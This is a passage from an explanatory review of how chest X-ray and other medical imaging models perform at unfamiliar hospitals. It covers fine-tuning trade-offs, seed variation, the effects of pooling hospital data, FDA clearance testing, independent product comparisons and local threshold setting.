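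Their best method there matches films from different sources that have the same diagnosis and seem alike, and trains the network to represent them similarly. It does the same for altered copies of a single film. This raised accuracy on the RSNA films to 64.3%, recovering about half of the difference. But when CheXpert was the test set, the same method scored 60.6%, slightly below ordinary training at 60.9%, and another method did best with 64.4%. A developer who didn't know the new hospital's films in advance couldn't have known which method to use.

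### How fine-tuning can damage a pretrained network

Most medical imaging models begin as networks pretrained on other images. The developer can then retrain only the last layer or fine-tune every layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten pairs of data sources, starting from good pretrained networks. The pairs included photographs, sketches and satellite images, but no medical images.

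| Training | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Every layer | 85% | 59% |
| Last layer first, then every layer | about 86% | about 69% |

Fine-tuning every layer instead of only the last raised the in-distribution score by 2 points and lowered the out-of-distribution score by 7. The starting network and training data were the same, so this is a trade-off in the strict sense.

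A small example shows how the damage happens. Suppose the severity of a disease is the sum of two signs, x₁ and x₂, and a pretrained network already gives the two signs equal weight. The prediction is

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained weights, both 1, and v is the new last layer, which starts at 0. At hospital A, only the first sign ever appears.

If the developer trains only the last layer, v rises to 1 and the prediction is correct for both signs, even though A's films never showed the second sign.

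If the developer trains everything, v and b₁ change together, while b₂ stays at 1 because the films at A provide no training signal for it. With very small training steps, v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the predictions at A are perfect. But the second sign now counts for only 0.79 × 1 = 0.79, so a patient at hospital B who has only that sign gets a severity score 21% too low.

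Stopping early doesn't solve this, because the weight on the second sign rises from 0 to 0.79 during training and never reaches 1. A developer who tracked the score at B would see it improve throughout and have no reason to stop, although training only the last layer would have given a better model. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for a larger class of simple networks, and their experiments agree with it.

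The third row of the table shows their remedy, which is to train the last layer first. In the example, v is then already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to correct and the features don't change. Real pretrained features never fit a new task perfectly, so full fine-tuning still improves them a little, but it distorts them much less.

Fine-tuning every layer does this damage only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. When the two data sources were very similar, it gave better results on both, and it could also do better out of distribution when the pretrained network was of lower quality. A network pretrained on everyday photographs may not have very good features for X-rays, and films from two hospitals look more alike than photographs and sketches do. The 7-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of what a radiology developer should expect.

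Freezing the features doesn't fully protect accuracy at outside hospitals either. Teney and colleagues trained only the last layer in their Camelyon17 experiment, and longer training still lowered accuracy at the outside hospital. The frozen features had already been learned from the benchmark's own hospitals, so they may have included shortcuts that the last layer could use.

Fine-tuning does not have to cancel the benefits of pretraining. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a network that OpenAI pretrained on images and their captions, with only a few examples per task. The fine-tuned CLIP outperformed image-only networks on datasets from WILDS.

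### Larger pretraining and random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues compared ordinary and large-scale pretraining, again with everyday photographs. They trained 50 networks of a standard design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a bigger network that had first learned from the much larger JFT-300M collection. The bigger network scored higher both on ImageNet (86.2% against 75.9%) and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and places (52.0% against 25.9%). However, the networks differed in size as well as in pretraining.

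Scores still varied by chance with pretraining. The 30 copies differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ImageNet and 0.5 points on ObjectNet.

The same team repeated the experiment with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies on images from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the AUROC varied more between copies than on the standard test set.

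Small test sets produce more variation by chance, and this one had only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard set. But a statistical test that accounted for the sizes still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. For an image from the fifth camera, a predicted risk of 30% could be about right from one copy and badly wrong from the other, and the benchmark results would not show this.

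In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues took ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on each skin type in the ordinary test set. Accuracy on Fitzpatrick type IV, a fairly dark skin type, varied between copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03, 798 cases). The variation for type II was consistent with chance. The researchers call these results exploratory, and one such p-value isn't strong evidence when several skin types were tested.

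### When a second hospital makes things worse

Adding training films from another hospital seems likely to weaken hospital-specific shortcuts. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with the Boston, Stanford, NIH and PadChest collections. They trained one network on a single collection and another of the same design on that collection plus a second, then tested both on held-out films from the two collections. They repeated this for all 12 ordered pairs of collections and nine labels, giving 108 comparisons.

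They divided the test films into four groups, the diseased and the healthy films from each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the group where the network did worst. Adding films from the second hospital to the training set lowered this accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included films from that hospital.

As in the study by Zech and colleagues, the hospitals differ in how common each disease is. Here 6.82% of about 243,000 Boston films are labelled with pneumonia, and 1.31% of about 113,000 NIH films. Boston therefore supplies 68% of the films in the combined set but 92% of those labelled with pneumonia.

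Suppose a shadow is 20 times as common on films with pneumonia as on films without it. At Boston's rate of pneumonia, a film with this shadow has a 59% chance of showing the disease. At the NIH's rate, the chance is 21%. A network trained only on Boston films learns Boston's rate, so it gives a film with this shadow a probability of 59% whichever hospital it comes from. With a threshold of 50%, it flags the film in both cases. A network trained on both hospitals together can learn to give the NIH film 21%, and would then miss NIH patients with pneumonia whom the first network would have flagged.

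The results fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital did harm, accuracy rose in the groups that a model using the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell in the others. Even an 8 × 8 pixel crop from the centre of a film was enough to distinguish Boston or Stanford films from NIH or PadChest films 99.6% of the time.

But different disease rates alone don't predict the harm. The rate of enlarged hearts differs even more between hospitals than the rate of pneumonia, at 17.05% in Boston and 2.51% at the NIH, yet adding a hospital to the training data nearly always improved results for enlarged hearts. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network needs the shortcut less because an enlarged heart is easier to see. That fits the marker example, in which the marker matters only when the clear signs leave a case undecided.

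The 43% figure probably overstates the harm to a hospital that sets its own threshold. In the example, the network's lower score for the NIH film is justified, since four out of five such films there don't show pneumonia. Lowering all its NIH scores this way doesn't change the AUROC within the NIH, and a lower threshold there would recover the missed patients. This may also be why Zech and colleagues, who measured AUROC, found that the network trained on two hospitals did best at a third.

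The danger is greater at a hospital that supplied no training films. There, the network may treat some films as if they came from Boston and others as if they came from the NIH, for reasons unrelated to the patients. Compton and colleagues didn't measure this, because they tested the network only on films from the two hospitals in the combined training set.

A simple remedy is to balance the disease rates by discarding healthy films from the hospital with the lower rate. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital had done harm, but the two-hospital network then beat the single-hospital one in only 33 of them. One reason is that balancing discards data. Matching the NIH's pneumonia rate to Boston's would remove about 81% of the NIH films. Balancing also made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had helped.

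### Which changes cost something elsewhere

The table sorts the experiments that measured the effect of a change both on familiar and on unfamiliar data.

| Change | ID score | OOD score | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on one type of image (Lai and colleagues) | Up | Up | Eight medical types |
| Larger network and more pretraining (D'Amour and colleagues) | Up | Up | Everyday photographs |
| Last layer first, then every layer, instead of every layer at once (Kumar and colleagues) | Up | Up | Mostly everyday photographs |
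| New random seed (D'Amour and colleagues) | Nearly the same | Varies | Retinal photographs |
| Every layer instead of the last one (Kumar and colleagues) | Up | Down | Mostly everyday photographs |

The table omits UniRG-CXR because its SFT version has no published outside score, and the experiments on pooled hospitals because both test hospitals also supplied training films. ChexReason would belong in the last row if its result held up with matching findings and several seeds. For medical images, the best-supported entry in that row is still training the last layer for longer on Camelyon17.

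A simple change, training the last layer first, avoided the only trade-off in the table. It gave higher scores on both kinds of data than either of the usual methods, so the loss came from the order of training rather than an unavoidable conflict between the two scores.

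## Products in hospitals: approval tests, independent comparisons and local validation

To sell a model to American hospitals, a vendor has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rather than rank highly on a benchmark. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. About 96% came through the 510(k) route, in which the vendor shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

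Once a product matches the older device in a test of equivalence, another 0.001 of AUROC doesn't help the vendor at the FDA, though it could move a model up several places on the CheXpert leaderboard. The test isn't always demanding. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, note that a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI.

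The test data are usually private. Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues examined, 612 had none online. Public leaderboards therefore probably have little direct influence on which products reach hospitals. They may have an indirect influence, because a vendor can still train on public films or copy a network design that did well on a leaderboard. A private test set can also act as a benchmark if the vendor keeps using it to choose between versions.

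### How many hospitals the tests cover

*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 93 devices (72%) did not report a test at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, and 12 of those gave one or two. Vendors had tested 126 of the devices only on data from before deployment.

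To see what a single-site test could miss, the same team trained three models to detect a collapsed lung, one each on chest X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Boston, and tested each model at all three sites. Accuracy dropped substantially away from the training site, and the drop differed by race. On Boston patients, the AUROC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained in Boston, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two.

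Wu and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in patient demographics, but their experiment can't establish this. The NIH's different labelling rules and the chest drains in many of its films could also have contributed. The experiment tested research models, each trained at one hospital. Four products for flagging collapsed lungs already had FDA clearance at the time (PharmaNewsIntel, *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*), but the experiment didn't include them.

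Reporting has improved since. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries from 1995 to 2025. The share that mentioned a test at several sites rose from about 20% to over 50%, but the share with a prospective test, which collects data while the device is in use, stayed near 10%. People checked a sample and found that GPT-4.1 was right about 85% of the summaries it had marked as multi-site, so the recent figure may be slightly too high.

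The public summaries may also understate how much testing vendors do. *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, by Carey, reports this argument from Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, who have developed FDA-cleared devices. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several sites not used for training, even where the summary doesn't mention them. As developers, they have an interest in defending the process, but the FDA's written advice supports their account. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the agency advises in its guidance on planned updates that test data should generally come from several sites other than those used for training.

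If this is what usually happens, most products have passed some external validation before any hospital buys them, unlike most published research models. But the tests are small. Among the devices for which Lin and colleagues could find the figures, the medians were four sites and 300 patients. A test of that size has about 75 patients per site. If a third of them have the disease, each site has 25 cases from which to estimate sensitivity. For a true sensitivity of 80%, that estimate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Such a test could detect a product that fails everywhere outside its training hospitals, but it could easily miss one that fails at a single site.

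Estimates of how many devices were clinically tested differ widely. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found a clinical performance study for 56% of 903 devices and an explicit statement that there was none for 24%. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, counted clinical testing for only 29% of 717 radiology devices, and tests with a human operator for 8%. The teams covered different devices and may have defined "clinical" differently. The list also includes products that make no diagnosis, such as programs that remove noise from scans, and about a quarter of Alshahrani's entries are scanners and other imaging machines with some AI inside.

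### Four products on the same Danish films

Independent comparisons test several products on the same films, which vendors' own tests rarely do. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) used chest X-rays from 2,040 consecutive adult patients at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. The products came from Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Two thoracic radiologists, who could see each patient's earlier and later images, labelled every film, and a third settled disagreements.

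The table gives the range across the four products. In airspace disease, fluid or other material fills part of the lung, as in pneumonia.

| Finding | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity, films with no or one finding | Specificity, films with four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 0.83–0.88 | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.89–0.97 | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
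| Pleural effusion | 0.94–0.97 | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

These are respectable results on unselected patients, and the labels were much better than those of the public datasets. But the products produced more false alarms than the radiologists' original reports did. They also missed many small findings, with sensitivity ranging from 9% to 94% for small collapsed lungs and small effusions.

The last two columns suggest how the same product's alert rate could differ between hospitals. For example, a hypothetical product might raise false alarms for airspace disease on 5% of simple disease-free films and 40% of complicated ones. It would then raise about 7 false alarms per 100 disease-free films at a clinic where 5% of those films are complicated, and 19 at a hospital where 40% are. The rate could also differ in this way between two wards of one hospital.

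The figures pool films from all four hospitals, so they don't show whether the best product at one was also the best at the others. For pleural effusion, the worst product's AUROC was only 0.03 below the best's, so a buyer's choice would have made little difference on that measure.

### Approval scores and later results

A direct test of whether high-scoring products perform worse than expected in hospitals would compare many products' scores at approval with their scores at hospitals that later installed them. Plesner and colleagues measured only the hospital scores. Approval scores are often impossible to find. Windecker and colleagues found an AUROC for 82 of the 505 devices that had a clinical performance study. Without approval scores, nobody outside the companies can calculate the gap or check whether the products with the highest scores kept their lead.

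A prostate MRI product comes nearest to such a comparison. It has a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. In the review by Suleman and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.95 in internal validation and 0.91 on outside data. At the threshold in use, sensitivity fell from 96% to 95% and specificity from 68% to 67%, a difference doctors would hardly have noticed. The model for neck fractures in the same review, whose false alarms rose steeply on outside patients, came from a public challenge of the Radiological Society of North America. A critic of leaderboards would expect the challenge model to get worse on outside data than the product did, but the two models do different tasks, and the outside patients in the fracture study were older.

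Evidence of a trade-off would require comparing two versions of one product. Many such pairs should exist. Alshahrani grouped the 1,614 authorisations by manufacturer and product name and found 1,195 distinct devices, so roughly 400 entries are probably repeat authorisations, many of them for newer versions. A hospital or research group could run both versions on the same films and see whether the update helped there. Some updates will never appear on the list of authorisations, because the FDA now lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance and make them without a new submission, as Li and colleagues explain.

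Recalls can't fill this gap. Windecker and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 8% of the devices whose summaries stated that there was no clinical study, against 3% of those with one. But manufacturers recalled 12% of the devices that included hardware and only 2% of those that were purely software, so a missing study may just be a sign that the device includes hardware. The reasons for recall that Lin and colleagues list are mostly faults such as lost scans, wrong doses and short battery life, not poor accuracy at a new hospital.

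Trials could at least show whether patients benefit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial. They looked for trials through the links in FDA summaries, so they would have missed any that a vendor or hospital started after clearance.

### Should one model serve every hospital?

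Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, dispute the assumption that a lower score at another hospital is a defect. They describe an imaginary hospital A that builds a system to predict a contagious bowel infection, and a prospective study confirms that it works well there. Hospital B adopts the system and gets poor results, because A has a programme to control the use of antibiotics and B doesn't. Futoma and colleagues see no reason why A should give up a system that helps its patients. They argue that the demand for universal models often produces mediocre models for many sites, when a local model could have been good at one.

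In the marker example, this argument would favour the model that uses the marker, as long as it is used only at hospital A, because it is 6.4 points more accurate for A's patients than the model that also works at B.

One answer is that hospital A will not stay the same. If it changes its printing software, the marker disappears and the model immediately becomes less accurate. Futoma and colleagues accept this, and say that any system in clinical use has to keep working over time and needs close monitoring. The other answer, which applies particularly to imaging, is that part of the extra local accuracy may have no clinical value. Doctors already know that a patient is in intensive care, so they learn nothing new from a model that raises its estimate because it recognises the ward. A model that detects a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it is even less useful, because the patient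 is already being treated.

In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that a model that predicts something biological from biological measurements should work everywhere, and says he would distrust one that didn't. But readmission depends on how a hospital runs, so he sees no reason to expect the same model to predict it in both Palo Alto and Mumbai. For such tasks, he wants hospitals to share "recipes" for training and testing local models.

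Shah also puts the prediction of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in the second group. More than half of US hospitals used a sepsis model sold by the records company Epic. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite findings that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. These figures fit Shah's view, but they alone don't show that the model had ever done better elsewhere.

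By this distinction, most of the models in the debate about CheXpert should generalise, because the conditions they detect, such as a collapsed lung, are biological. Futoma and colleagues also name imaging as a field where a widely usable model may be feasible, though not one that is immune to the problem. But an X-ray also carries information specific to the hospital, such as the scanner, the ward name and the habit of taking X-rays at the bedside. The labels are specific to the hospital too when they come from its reports.

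Local models also have practical drawbacks. Suppose a small hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays and 10 of them show a collapsed lung. If a model detects 8 of the 10, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 25 percentage points. To narrow this to 5 points, radiologists would have to label about 25,000 films to find about 250 cases. A hospital with too few cases to test a model properly would struggle to train one. If each hospital had its own model, a patient's estimated risk could also rise from 20% to 40% after a transfer merely because the second hospital used a different model.

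Pooling small studies would help with the first problem. *RAISE* (2023), a set of proposals for the safe use of AI in radiology, recommends that vendors make it easy for potential buyers to test a product on their own data, and that researchers combine the resulting small studies. Many hospitals would then use the same model, but each would check it locally. Shah likewise says that hospitals should always test a model they buy.

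### What a new threshold can repair

Hospitals can often fix a product that raises too many alerts by changing its threshold, but whether this works depends on what went wrong. Suppose a product's scores for healthy and diseased films each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At hospital A, the healthy curve is centred on 0 and the diseased curve on 2, and the vendor sets the threshold at 1.

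At hospital B, a different scanner raises every score by 1. At hospital C, scores for healthy films still centre on 0, but those for diseased films centre on 1 because the product relies partly on a cue that is missing there.

| Hospital | AUROC | Detected and false alarms at the vendor's threshold | Detected and false alarms at a local threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 84% and 16% | No change needed |
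| B | 0.92 | 98% and 50% | 84% and 16% (threshold 2) |
| C | 0.76 | 50% and 16% | 84% and 50% (threshold 0) |

B can fix its problem by raising its threshold to 2, because the product still ranks films there as well as it did at A. C can choose between missing half of the cases and raising false alarms on half of the healthy films. No threshold will give it A's results, because the product is worse there at ranking diseased films above healthy ones.

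Recalibration has the same limit. A product is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the films it gives a 30% risk show the disease. A hospital where the disease is rarer can convert the scores into lower, more accurate probabilities, but AUROC does not change if the films stay in the same order. In the earlier example, neither remedy would make the model rank films by the faint sign instead of the marker.

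In Denmark, thresholds probably explain much of the difference between the products on pleural effusion. One detected 62% of cases and another 95%, but their AUROCs were nearly equal, so a hospital could have narrowed the gap by changing the thresholds. The neck-fracture model looks more like hospital C. If its threshold had merely been too low for the new patients, it should have detected noticeably more fractures along with its extra false alarms, but its sensitivity rose by only 1 percentage point.

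Programmes that screen for tuberculosis already set thresholds locally. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), the World Health Organization recommends a short study on the people a programme screens. The study should confirm that the chosen threshold reaches a preset sensitivity, and measure how many people would be sent for further tests at that threshold. The programme should repeat the check after a substantial software update. Buyers can also consult an independent platform run by the organisation FIND, which tests competing products on X-rays mostly from low- and middle-income countries.

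A hospital buying a product first needs to know whether it can change the threshold. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that the labelling explain this and break down performance by site and by imaging equipment. The breakdown by equipment matters because a hospital may own two scanners, one like A's and one like B's. The product's overall AUROC there would be lower than 0.92, even though it ranks the films from each scanner as well as before. Setting a separate threshold for each scanner would solve the problem.

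Even a small hospital can do part of this work without labelling anything. If a product flags 10% of 1,000 films, the margin of error on that rate is about 2 percentage points, so the hospital can notice a jump after it updates the software or installs a new scanner. It can't tell from the rate alone whether the extra alerts are correct. Radiologists have to read some of the films to find that out and to tell B's problem from C's.
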